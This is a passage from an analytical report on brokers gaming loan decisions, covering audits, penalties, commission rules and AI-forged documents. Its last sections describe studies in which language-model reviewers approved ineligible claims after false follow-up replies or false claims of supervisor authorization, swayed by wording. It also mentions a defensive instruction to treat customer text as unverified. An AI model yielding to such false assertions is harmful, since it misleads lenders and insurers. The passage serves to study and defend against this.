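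*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious applicants, who change their inputs only if they would then pass under every rule the institution might be using. Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off at 600 but says only that it lies somewhere between 600 and 630. A cautious broker would have to raise a client's score to 630, which is not worthwhile for any client with a true score below 600. The lender then makes no mistakes, although some brokers may waste effort on clients who would have passed anyway.

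Hikri and Rosenfeld found that a vague cut-off works only by suppressing manipulation, just as making manipulation harder would. Vagueness about the weights can do more than suppress manipulation. On artificial data built from three rules, accuracy rose from 88.4% when the institution announced one rule to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. However, a moderate amount of vagueness usually gave the best results.

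Neither approach would work for long on regular brokers. Those who can estimate their clients' scores will soon see people near 605 pass, and will stop believing that the cut-off might be 630.

### Deciding by lottery

An institution can publish its rule and still discourage lying if it leaves some decisions to chance. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and lying costs half as much as an approval is worth. Any fixed rule gets only half of the decisions right, because every unqualified applicant gains by imitating a qualified one. If the institution instead approves everyone who looks qualified and a random half of everyone else, lying raises an unqualified applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth only as much as lying costs, so everyone tells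 the truth and 75% of the decisions are right.

The hypothetical lender could raise the chance of approval by one thirtieth per point, from zero at 585 to certainty at 615. Each false point would add 10 to the broker's expected fee and cost the broker 10, so a slightly gentler slope would make lying unprofitable. On the previous section's counts, the lender would approve about 140 unqualified applicants and refuse about 165 qualified ones. Those 305 mistakes are fewer than a fixed cut-off of 600 would produce if lying brokers submitted more than 26% of applications, and fewer than a cut-off of 630 would if they submitted less than 76%.

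Repeated attempts would defeat the randomization. A client with a 50% chance of approval on each draw has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five draws, so the lender must make one draw per customer and reuse it, even if a different broker submits the next application.

The lender would also be tempted to cheat, because once everyone tells the truth, it can make fewer mistakes by quietly going back to a fixed cut-off of 600. Braverman and Garg proved that, in a model where a single number describes each applicant, this temptation exists whenever a random rule beats the best fixed one. They also point out that the law may require identical decisions for identical applicants. Even where it doesn't, a customer with a score of 610 who loses the draw has a reasonable complaint.

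Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) found in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that an institution does better if it draws a rule first and shows it to the applicant. This looks like the opposite of Braverman and Garg's conclusion about timing, since applicants in their model know only the probabilities when they respond.

The two papers study different problems. Braverman and Garg assume that the institution already knows its applicants and their costs. Ahmadi and colleagues study an institution that is still learning, while an opponent who can't see the randomly drawn rule sends it the most troublesome applicants. A broker can play the role of this opponent, because brokers both choose which customers to bring and fill in their forms. Showing brokers the drawn rule would therefore give them information that the model withholds from the opponent.

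### Hiding what the lender already knows

A lender can be open about its rule and still hide what it knows about a particular customer. Feess and Schieble (1998), in *Credit Scoring and Incentives for Loan Officers in a Principal Agent Model*, ask whether a bank should show its automatic score to a loan officer who is about to investigate a borrower. Investigation takes effort that the bank can't observe, and the officer may lie about the result.

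If the bank reveals the score to the officer, it can pay for more effort on borrowers who look risky. If it hides the score, the bank can check the officer's report against it, because an officer who hasn't seen the score can't adjust the report to match. The paper derives a contract that pays the officer only if the report agrees with the hidden score and, for a "good" report, only if the borrower also repays.

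Feess and Schieble concluded that hiding the score from the loan officer is often better, though banks at the time usually revealed it. Revealing it can be better only if extra effort doesn't become burdensome too quickly, good borrowers are fairly scarce, and a good score is very informative. The case for hiding is stronger if the officer's pay can't depend on repayment. However, the officer in their model can earn money by reporting a bad borrower, which a broker paid by volume can't.

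This result conflicts with the two in favor of openness largely because the bank is hiding a score rather than the decision rule. In the models of Ghalme et al. and Shao et al., applicants who don't know the rule distort their data in ways that the institution can't predict. Feess and Schieble's score comes from sources such as company accounts and bank records, so hiding it from the officer doesn't make it less accurate. For the van loan, this suggests that the bank should explain which facts matter but withhold its account history from the broker until the broker has committed to figures for income and debts.

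Disclosing how an algorithm works may affect the lender and its customers differently. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a ride-hailing study in which language models played drivers, found that the effect of disclosure depended on how the platform dispatched drivers. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which publishing an algorithm often helps the firm but not necessarily its users.

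A lender can estimate how much worse a public rule would perform than a hidden one without publishing anything. Björkegren and colleagues suggest comparing how the best hidden rule would perform if nobody gamed it with how the best public rule would perform after people responded to it. The difference is an upper limit on the loss from disclosure, because people game hidden rules too. Disclosing the rule to a few brokers would be a more direct test, but they could tell the others.

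### Why customers need reasons

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that institutions invoke gaming too readily. In their view, disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold. The rule must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the institution wants to know. The disclosure must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worthwhile for them. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving or correcting a mistake about them.

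Debts that a broker types in can meet all four conditions. A smaller loan doesn't meet the last, because it actually reduces the lender's risk, and an account history supplied by the bank generally doesn't meet the second. But Cofone and Strandburg are writing about applicants, and intermediaries make more facts easy to game than their argument suggests. A broker can change the entry for last month's income in seconds, even though the customer can't change the income itself.

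The argument for giving customers reasons is still strong. A customer who learns that the lender counted a car loan they have already paid off can get the mistake corrected. Another may learn that a cheaper van would make the loan affordable. Without reasons, both depend on a broker who claims to know what the lender wants, and who may have entered the wrong figure.

Secrecy also protects bad lenders because, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, an institution can cite gaming to conceal a careless or biased rule. They would have institutions start by disclosing error rates, overall and by group, since these don't help anyone falsify a form, and disclose more if the figures look bad. Institutions could show an auditor details that they withhold from brokers.

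### US and EU rules on explaining refusals

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or a notice of the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and a lender may name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, including any credit score the lender used and the key factors behind it.

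Regulation B also lets a third party deliver the notice, as long as the notice identifies the lender. An American customer may therefore hear the reasons for a refusal only from the broker whose false entry caused the refusal.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the court ruled that handing over a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information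 to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers many consumer loans but not ordinary mortgages. When an assessment involves automated processing, customers can ask for an explanation from a person, give their own view and request a review. If the lender refuses an application, it must tell the customer without delay.

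These rights belong to the customer, and none of these rules entitles the broker to an exact score. But the kind of explanation the European court suggested, such as "you would have passed with debts of 9,600", is also what someone probing the system wants to know. The lender can't stop customers from passing this on to the broker, so it also has to control what the broker can change afterwards.

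### Designs that make probing harder

| Design | How it hinders probing | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay results | A ten-answer search takes days instead of minutes | Slows urgent purchases, and customers may have a right to prompt notice |
| Give coarse reasons | Names the problem without the amount that would pass | Less useful for planning, and may not satisfy a request for an explanation |
| Lock verified fields | The broker can't replace a figure from the bank or employer | The source may be wrong, so customers need a way to challenge it |
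| Require evidence for a changed field | Each false trial needs a false document | Honest corrections take longer |
| Send reasons to the customer | The customer can spot figures they never gave | Doesn't help if the customer is complicit or the contact details are the broker's |

A lender that delayed every result would lose business to competitors that answer in minutes. Delaying only refusals is pointless, because a broker who doesn't get an immediate approval can infer a refusal. It is better to answer first submissions immediately and hold the result until the next working day only when a broker has changed a past fact. Most customers would never notice, but a broker who changed such facts repeatedly to find a version that passes would need about two working weeks to get ten answers.

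Requiring evidence is probably the most useful of the five, since it separates corrections from guesses. Quote tools can stay fast if brokers can change only the terms the customer chooses, while income and debts remain as first entered.

For the van loan, the lender would tell the broker that it had refused the application because the debts were too high for the income. It would send the customer the same reason directly, along with the income of 2,900 and debts of 14,000 it had used. The broker could immediately try a loan of 11,000. If the broker wanted to change the debts to 9,000, the lender would score the application again only after receiving the letter from the car lender. Otherwise, the broker could find out whether a forged letter would get the loan approved before deciding whether to forge one.

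## Setting pay, audits and penalties

Even if a lender demands evidence for every changed figure, a broker can still submit a forged letter or enter a false figure from the start. Whether the broker profits from such a lie depends on how much it earns, how often the lender finds it and what the broker loses if caught.

### What a lie has to cost

Suppose the truth would certainly lead to a refusal, while a lie earns the hypothetical broker the fee of 300. The lender finds the lie with probability p and claws back the fee. The broker's expected gain is then

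(1 − p) × 300,

which stays above zero unless the lender catches every lie. Clawback only returns the broker to the position that honesty would have produced, so a lie can win and can't lose. To remove the gain, the lender needs a further penalty F, on top of the returned fee, large enough that

(1 − p) × 300 − pF ≤ 0, or F ≥ 300(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of catching a lie | Expected gain with clawback alone | Further penalty needed |
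|---|---|---|
| 2% | 294 | 14,700 |
| 10% | 270 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 240 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 150 | 300 |

A lender that checks 2% of its files and finds every lie in them needs a penalty of 14,700, almost half of what the broker earns from this lender in a year. The penalty must be higher if the checks miss some lies. If the lender checks 10% of files but finds only four in five of the lies in them, p is 8% and the penalty rises from 2,700 to 3,450.

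Lying may also take effort. In the van application, the cost of that effort, given earlier as 120, reduces the broker's gain to 180. The penalty needed at a 2% chance of detection then falls to 180/0.02 − 300, or 8,700. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, call this remaining gain a rent. In their model, lying stops once the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss equals or exceeds the rent. A lender that checks debts well can therefore give debts more weight in the score.

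Bigger commissions require much larger penalties or much more detection to deter lying. For ING's upfront commission of 3,575 on a 500,000 mortgage, a 2% check would need a penalty of about 175,000, which few brokers could pay. If the most a lender could realistically take from a broker were 15,000, including the commission, it would have to catch about 24% of lies.

Lenders mostly punish brokers by ending the contract, which costs the hypothetical broker 30,000 in the following year alone. This works well against occasional lying. A broker who submits ten extra false files in a year can expect to keep 2,940 in fees, but has an 18% chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of about 5,500. But a lender can end a contract only once, so a broker who submits a hundred extra false files comes out ahead, expecting to keep 29,400 in fees against an expected loss of 26,000. The lender can remove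 this incentive by reading more of the broker's files after finding one false figure, and taking back the fee on each false file.

### Which files to check

The lender can also raise p without doing more checks. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an institution that announces its audit policy and has a limited number of audits. If an approval is worth 1, the fine is c and the chance of an audit is φ, the gain from lying is

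1 − (1 + c)φ.

This is the condition above with the fee scaled to 1, so a penalty of 14,700 corresponds to c = 49. They proved that, with a fixed cut-off, the best policy is equally likely to audit every approved report that could be a lie, and never audits reports that must be true.

Suppose the lender can afford 200 checks a year. They cover 2% of loans if spread over all 10,000. But if 8,000 of those loans would have passed on source-verified data alone, whatever the broker typed in the other fields, a lie could have changed the decision only on the remaining 2,000. Using all 200 checks on that group covers 10% of it and cuts the penalty needed from 14,700 to 2,700.

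If the lender narrowed its checks further, to the 600 or so loans that score from 600 to 609, it could check a third of them and cut the required penalty to 600. But a broker who learned of the policy would exaggerate slightly more, score 610 and avoid any check. Estornell and colleagues therefore recommend equal chances of being checked. They assume that a big lie takes no more effort than a small one. If bigger lies take more effort, the lender can check somewhat less often at higher scores, as long as it still checks some of those loans.

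The same problem arises when a lender chooses which facts to check. A lender might replace 200 full checks with 400 that cover only income, but brokers could then leave out debts instead of overstating income. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, checking one fact becomes more valuable when the lender also checks the others that a liar could use, because a liar needs only one unchecked fact. Full checks on fewer files will often be better.

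The lender should still check a few of the other 8,000 loans at random. Those checks do little to deter lying, but they test the lender's belief that the broker's entries couldn't have mattered.

Setting the penalty exactly at the break-even point is unwise, because a broker who expects to earn the same either way may still lie. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that such a broker does whatever is worst for the auditor, so the best policy is slightly past break-even. They also find that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the reports, so a lender could reasonably fix its audit rates for the year and announce them.

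Das and colleagues give two examples of how governments set fines. China's export control authority charges five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, while Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. If a caught liar loses ten times the gain in total, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. If the loss is five times the gain, the chance has to be 20%. The hypothetical lender's penalty of 2,700 plus the returned fee comes to ten times the gain.

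Some of the money for audits might be better spent on making honesty easier. Estornell et al. (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse Through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, found that even an institution interested only in its own returns would spend a considerable part of its audit budget subsidizing real improvements by applicants. A lender that uses brokers could similarly pay for employers' confirmation of applicants' income, though this would subsidize proof rather than improvement.

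### Volume-based pay at an American bank

All of this treats the fee as given, but the lender also chooses how to pay. The volume-pay experiment that Agarwal and Ben-David studied took place in 2005 in the New England division of a large American bank, which moved about half of more than 130 small-business loan officers to the new scheme. The bank chose them by which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held their records. That isn't random, but the two groups had looked alike the year before.

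The officers on the new scheme received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

The bank wanted the officers to find new customers, but applications neither increased nor improved. Instead, the officers approved more of the applications they already had and made the loans about 15% larger. They lent more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Defaults rose by 28%, from a base of 4.3% of loans, so the bank abandoned the scheme early in 2006.

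There is little sign that false inputs caused this. The credit scores came from an outside agency, officers had little control over collateral valuations, and the risk ratings they gave approved customers were no better than the other group's. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that officers overlooked unfavorable impressions that would once have led them to refuse. A lender with fully verified data could have had the same problem, and the 5% quality test evidently didn't prevent it.

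### An experiment with Indian loan officers

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, observed individual decisions much more closely. They paid 206 Indian loan officers to judge real small-business applications that a lender had already processed, and the payments depended on what had happened to each loan. Each session had six files: four for loans that had performed, one for a loan that had gone bad and one for an application the lender had declined. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions.

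| Scheme | Approve a loan that performs | Approve a loan that defaults | Decline | Approving pays if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | 50% |
| Strong incentives | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | Any level |

The volume bonus raised the approval rate from 71% to about 79%. Strong incentives made officers about 11 percentage points less likely to approve bad loans while reducing total lending only slightly. They also raised the profit on each approved loan by roughly 3% of the typical loan size.

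Officers on the volume bonus still turned down about a fifth of the applications, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Professionals apparently don't always maximize their pay, at least when researchers are watching and the sums are small. The deterrence formula assumes they do, so it probably overstates the penalty most brokers need.

Officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness. These ratings didn't affect their pay or the loan decision, and the researchers told officers that nobody would review the ratings. Officers on the volume bonus still inflated their ratings, by as much as 0.16 standard deviations in the main estimates, although the paper's introduction gives 0.3. Cole and colleagues suggest that these officers may have looked less hard for bad signs, worried about approving loans they had rated poorly, or talked themselves into believing the loans were good.

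The officers couldn't alter the files, so this is evidence of biased judgment rather than false facts. It still matters to a lender, because loans approved under volume-based pay may look safer in the lender's records than they are.

Delaying the reward by three months weakened the effect of strong incentives. In sessions where officers had to pay to see more of a file, those on strong incentives bought about 1.7 more sections when the reward was immediate than when it was delayed. Delay also made the volume bonus less harmful, since officers approved just as many loans but the loans were more profitable.

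Cole and colleagues also tried something close to a clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, which the officers could lose through bad decisions. This had little clear effect. But 200 rupees was about $4.50, so we can't infer much from this about a clawback that takes a month's commission.

### Making brokers pay for defaults

A lender that skips most of the checking and instead charges brokers when loans default gives them a reason to be careful, but this is a poor way to deter lies.

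Suppose a false file earns the broker a fee of 300 and has a 10% chance of default. To cancel the fee on average, the lender must charge the broker 3,000 for each default. An honest broker averages 2.5 defaults a year and would lose 7,500, a quarter of the fees. The lender could raise the fee to compensate, but that also increases the reward for lying, so the charge must rise too. With a fee of 400 and a charge of 4,000 per default, the honest broker earns as much as before the charge was introduced, and a false file still earns nothing on average.

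The broker would then avoid any honest customer with more than a 10% chance of default, even one the lender wanted, but would still gain by submitting a false file with an 8% chance. Unlike a charge for defaults, which is the same for honest and false files of equal risk, a penalty for false figures gives the broker no reason to avoid honest customers.

In the Indian experiment, officers on strong incentives avoided applicants whose files had divided other officers' opinions, which gives some support to the worry about risky but eligible customers. An earlier draft by Cole and colleagues cites work by Banerjee, Cole and Duflo on Indian banks, where loan officers lent less and took fewer risks when monitoring increased. Some of the customers they avoided would presumably have repaid.

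Behr, Drexler, Gropp and Guettler studied a bank whose loan officers lost their bonus when defaults in their portfolio passed 3%. As their portfolios got worse, officers put more effort into monitoring existing borrowers and made fewer new loans, but the new loans were of above-average quality. The study did not measure whether officers falsified anything.

A sharp limit would be unfair at the hypothetical lender. With 100 loans and a 3% limit, a broker loses the whole bonus at the fourth default, and about 24% of honest brokers would reach four in a year by bad luck alone. A fifth default costs the broker nothing more, so the broker has no further reason to be careful that year. A charge that rises gradually with defaults over several years of loans would avoid both problems.

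Defaults also happen long after the sale. The van customer stopped paying after fourteen months, and by then the broker may have spent the fee or left the business. If a three-month delay weakened incentives in the experiment, a possible loss more than a year away may hardly affect what a broker types today.

The lender can get a quicker result by tying the delayed part of the fee to the file check rather than to repayment. It might pay 200 when it makes the loan and the other 100 after sixty days, once it has finished that month's checks. Most honest brokers would accept a two-month wait for a third of the fee, and the lender would still hold part of the fee if it found a false figure.

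### Rotating loan officers

Scrutiny by a colleague can improve reports without any change in pay. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely reassigned loan officers to different borrowers. According to the earlier draft by Cole and colleagues, officers had a significant incentive to present their loans as safer than they were unless a review was imminent. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor discover it.

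Of the pay and rotation studies here, this one comes closest to measuring misreporting itself. But the reports were officers' assessments of borrowers, and slanting an assessment is different from falsifying a debt figure.

| Study | What changed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Ben-David | Salary to volume-based pay | Approvals, loan size and defaults |
| Cole and colleagues | Size, timing and risk of payments | Effort, decisions, profit and inflated ratings |
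| Behr and colleagues | Distance from a 3% default limit | Effort and loan quality |
| Hertzberg and colleagues | Approach of a rotation | Accuracy of officers' reports |

Unlike Berg and colleagues at the European bank, none of them tracked changes to the facts on an application. A lender that changes its commission should therefore compare brokers' figures with outside records before and after the change, because default rates alone won't show whether brokers became more honest or only more careful.

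Customers choose their brokers, so a lender can't rotate them, but it can rotate the staff who deal with each broker. An employee who has approved a broker's files with little scrutiny for years has a reason not to find problems in them. The lender could also copy the other half of the Argentine arrangement by not penalizing errors that brokers report before a check finds them.

### Commission rules in the United States and Australia

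Governments have regulated mortgage commissions mainly to protect borrowers from bad advice. In the United States, the federal rule on loan originators' pay dates from 2011, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expanded it in 2013. It prohibits paying a broker or loan officer more for a mortgage with a higher interest rate or other particular terms, and generally stops a broker from collecting from both the borrower and the lender on the same loan. It also forbids steering a borrower to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. Some states impose a broader duty to act in the customer's interest.

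The rule still allows volume-based pay. A lender may pay a fixed percentage of the loan amount, and the official commentary permits pay based on total lending, long-term loan performance, or the accuracy and completeness of the originator's files. American lenders can therefore reward accurate applications.

A separate federal rule, which took effect in 2014, is more directly relevant to false inputs. For most mortgages, it requires lenders to verify the income or assets they rely on against reasonably reliable third-party records.

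Australia went further on brokers' duties. Since January 2021, mortgage brokers have had to act in the customer's best interests and put those interests ahead of their own. Accompanying rules banned bonuses for reaching volume targets and based upfront commission on the amount the customer draws down. They also limited clawback to two years and stopped brokers from passing its cost to customers. Because brokers are still paid by commission, they earn more from a larger loan and nothing if the lender refuses the application.

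Australian brokers owe their duty to the customer, who may want the false figure. A loan that someone can't repay probably doesn't serve their interests, so the duty should discourage some manipulation. But it protects a lender less when the customer could afford the loan and the broker inflated the income only to get past a cut-off.

Good evidence that either country's rules reduced misreporting is hard to find. American lenders had largely stopped making loans without proof of income after the 2008 crisis, before these rules existed, so comparing earlier and later loans would overstate the rules' effect. In Australia, the suspected frauds that banks reported in 2026 show that the rules didn't end false applications, but we can't tell from them how many there would have been without the rules. Comparing stated incomes with tax records before and after January 2021 would be a better test.

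### Penalties and honest mistakes

A high penalty with few checks can deter as well as a low penalty with many, but they affect honest brokers differently. Suppose each check costs 50, and 1% of checks on honest files lead to a false finding that the broker lied.

| | Check 2% of all loans | Check 10% of all loans | Check 10% of the 2,000 where a lie could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
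| Cost of checks | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Broker's loss per finding, including the fee | 15,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Honest files wrongly condemned | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The first two policies each take about 30,000 a year from honest brokers, one by taking half a year's income from two of them and the other by taking a tenth of a year's income from ten. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, because checks cost money. Someone who also counted that harm would choose more checks and lighter penalties. Targeting avoids much of this conflict because it keeps both the penalty and the number of checks low.

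In Das and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger penalty can never make the auditor or the public worse off, because the model assumes that only people who misreport ever pay it. No lender should assume this about its own checks.

A lender can also check too much. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, once the expected loss is enough to stop lying, further checks only catch honest people by mistake. But real brokers differ in how much they have to lose, so a checking rate that deters someone with 30,000 a year at stake may not deter someone about to retire. Deterring that last broker may cost more than it saves, so a lender that finds a few lies each year isn't necessarily checking too little.

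A lender could protect honest brokers by reserving the large penalty for cases where it can show that the broker knew the figure was false. The penalty would then apply less often, so it would have to be larger. If the lender catches 10% of lies and takes back the fee each time, but can prove knowledge in only half of them, the further penalty must rise from 2,700 to 5,400. A larger penalty is probably still better than fining brokers for typing errors, since anyone who fills in a hundred applications a year will make some.

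## Protecting AI systems that read applications and deal with brokers

A penalty for false figures works only if the lender can tell which figures are false, and language models make this harder. A language model is software that learns to read and write ordinary language from huge amounts of text. A lender might use one to read payslips, ask a broker about a gap in the file or recommend a decision. Companies increasingly let these models approve or deny refunds and insurance claims, according to *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

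Brokers also use AI. In a survey of over 250 brokers by the lender AD Mortgage, 55% said they used it regularly (National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training*). Most of that use is presumably harmless, such as drafting emails. But the same software can write a convincing fake letter from an employer, or produce fifty versions of an application with little more effort than one.

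For the hypothetical lender, each false point on the score cost a broker 10 in effort and risk, so a broker earning a fee of 300 could profitably add up to 30 points. If software halves that cost, the limit rises to 60 points, and the number of unqualified applicants whom brokers could profitably lift to the cut-off rises from 1,170 to about 2,250. The real increase is probably smaller, because software reduces the effort of forgery but not the risk of getting caught.

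### What the survey of 1,018 Australians measured

In an Australian survey that PureProfile ran for the research platform OurTop10, 18% of respondents admitted using AI to create or alter home loan paperwork. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports that 10% had used it on bank statements, 9% on employment documents, 6% on payslips or other proof of income, and 3% on a rival lender's rate offer, which can help in negotiating a better price.

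The survey relies on what borrowers say about themselves and doesn't measure what brokers do. Despite its headline, Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) points out that the survey didn't separate people who prepared truthful documents from people who falsified them. Martin describes the sample as nationally representative, while Information Age says it was made up of borrowers.

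The reported rates by age, 56% for Gen Z and 36% for Millennials, are also odd. If a fifth of the sample were Gen Z and a quarter were Millennials, the overall rate would be at least 20%, not 18%, even if nobody older had used AI. The sample may have contained few young people, or the percentages may be each generation's share of those who said yes, since they add up to 92%. The survey is a reason to plan for AI-made documents, but its 18% figure does not measure the rate of fraud.

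### Inspecting documents

Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity at Experian in Australia and New Zealand, says spotting false income documents by manual review is now "nearing on impossible" (Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*). Experian sells fraud checks, so it benefits if lenders believe this.

Christa Malkin of the aggregator AFG says altered documents usually contain detectable errors, such as a running balance that doesn't add up, spacing that shifts halfway down a page, or salary payments that don't match the payslips (Martin, 2026, *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*). Lenders should check every statement for these errors, since software can do it in seconds, but a forger can run the same checks before submitting the document.

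Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group, another aggregator, says that some would-be fraudsters subscribe to payroll systems to generate "legitimate" payslips. Inspecting such a payslip won't reveal that the job doesn't exist, because the document itself has nothing wrong with it.

### Checking income against tax records

It is more useful to ask where a figure in an application came from. Australia's two main banking associations want lenders to have access to tax office records, with the customer's consent, through the Consumer Data Right, the law behind the country's open banking system. A Senate committee's interim report agreed that this access would improve lending integrity, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026).

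Tax records are useful because overstating income to the tax office costs money. For them to match the van customer's false income of 3,200, someone would have to declare an extra 3,600 a year. At a 30% tax rate, that would cost 1,080, more than three times the broker's fee.

Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University, told Information Age that consent would mean little if nobody could get a mortgage without giving it. Zhong also worried that banks would use the data for marketing or pricing, and that a new store of sensitive data would attract thieves. Zhong instead proposed "verify, don't share", in which the lender learns only whether the declared income broadly matches the tax record.

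This protects privacy well, but a broad match leaves room to inflate the figure. If the service accepts anything within 10%, a broker can change 2,900 to 3,190 and still get a match. The lender should therefore ask for a narrow margin, and occasionally get the exact figure for a random sample of customers who agree to it.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the document | Careless alterations | A well-made forgery, or a payslip from real payroll software |
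| Get transactions from the bank | An altered bank statement | Payments that a friend makes to look like a salary |
| Ask the employer | An invented job or salary | An employer who is in on the lie |
| Compare with tax records | Income that nobody declared | A recent pay rise, pay cut or job loss |

Payments made to look like a salary can mislead a lender even when the data is verified at its source. Malkin calls this "salary staging" and says only careful questioning will expose it. A lender could also compare bank and tax records, since someone who stages a salary for three months may not have declared it for tax.

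### How wording can sway a decision

A language model that reads the whole application may be influenced by how well the broker writes, which an ordinary credit score ignores. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. To test each feature, they created two versions of an application that differed, as far as possible, only in that feature, and compared the decisions.

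Two of the seven models approved formally written applications more often than informal ones, Gemma 3 12B by 3.3 percentage points and Gemma 3 27B by 4.4. Signs of fluent English raised approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. Tone and fluency rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning, so a lender that read only that reasoning would probably miss their effect.

A broker who submits 150 applications a year might gain six or seven approvals from a 4.4-point advantage, worth about 2,000 in fees. Polishing the prose changes no facts, so it isn't manipulation, but it is unfair to customers with the same finances whose broker writes less well. The models in this experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

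Irrelevant personal details can also affect a model's recommendations. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of models on real mortgage applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, though simple changes to the instructions reduced the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of the models they tested favored minority applicants. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model and the test, a lender should keep names and similar details away from any model that influences a decision.

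In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied complaints about American financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money. Differences between groups, such as older and younger writing styles, were at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

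Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. The decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither model flagged, so altered facts don't fully explain the result.

This lets brokers probe the system without entering anything false. If a refused application has a 5% chance of approval each time software rewords it, the chance that at least one of 20 rewordings passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real applications would vary, from borderline cases that might pass quickly to hopeless ones that never would.

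Keeping the prose out of the decision altogether is safer than rewriting everything in one standard style. When Priest tried such rewriting, it removed about 90% of one model's differences by education and social class, but individual decisions were no more stable.

### Replying to a refusal

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of writing back after a refusal, which any broker might do. They prepared 130 requests for refunds, insurance payments and the like, each missing one required item. The model received written criteria, a fact sheet marked as verified and a note from the customer marked as unverified.

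In one case, a kitchen cabinet had fallen on a customer's stand mixer and plates, and the insurer had no proof that the customer owned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer falsely replied that a receipt was attached, and the model approved the claim. When the researchers put the same message in a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied the claim.

The table shows how often models approved these ineligible requests. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem before it answers. The added instruction was to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified.

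| Model | False claim in a new request | Same claim after a refusal | After a refusal, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, with reasoning | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |

GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, approved none of the ineligible requests. So choosing a better model may help more than any wording of the instructions, though Yao and colleagues tested only one model that strong.

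Arguments, emotional appeals and insults without new facts raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. False facts raised them much more, as did a false claim of authority in one case. With reasoning on, Seed approved 42.1% of ineligible requests when the note claimed that a supervisor had already authorized them.

The added instruction worked much less well for some models if the reviewer had first promised to consider more information. In that case, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the false claims. The instruction also made Haiku too cautious. When the verified fact sheet did contain the missing item, Haiku without reasoning approved 76.7% of requests, down from 86.2%.

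None of these experiments used brokers or anyone else paid for approvals, and no published study seems to have done so. Yao and colleagues used messages that a model had written in advance. A broker who sees which replies work and earns 300 for each success would probably do better than a fixed message.

### Instructions hidden in documents

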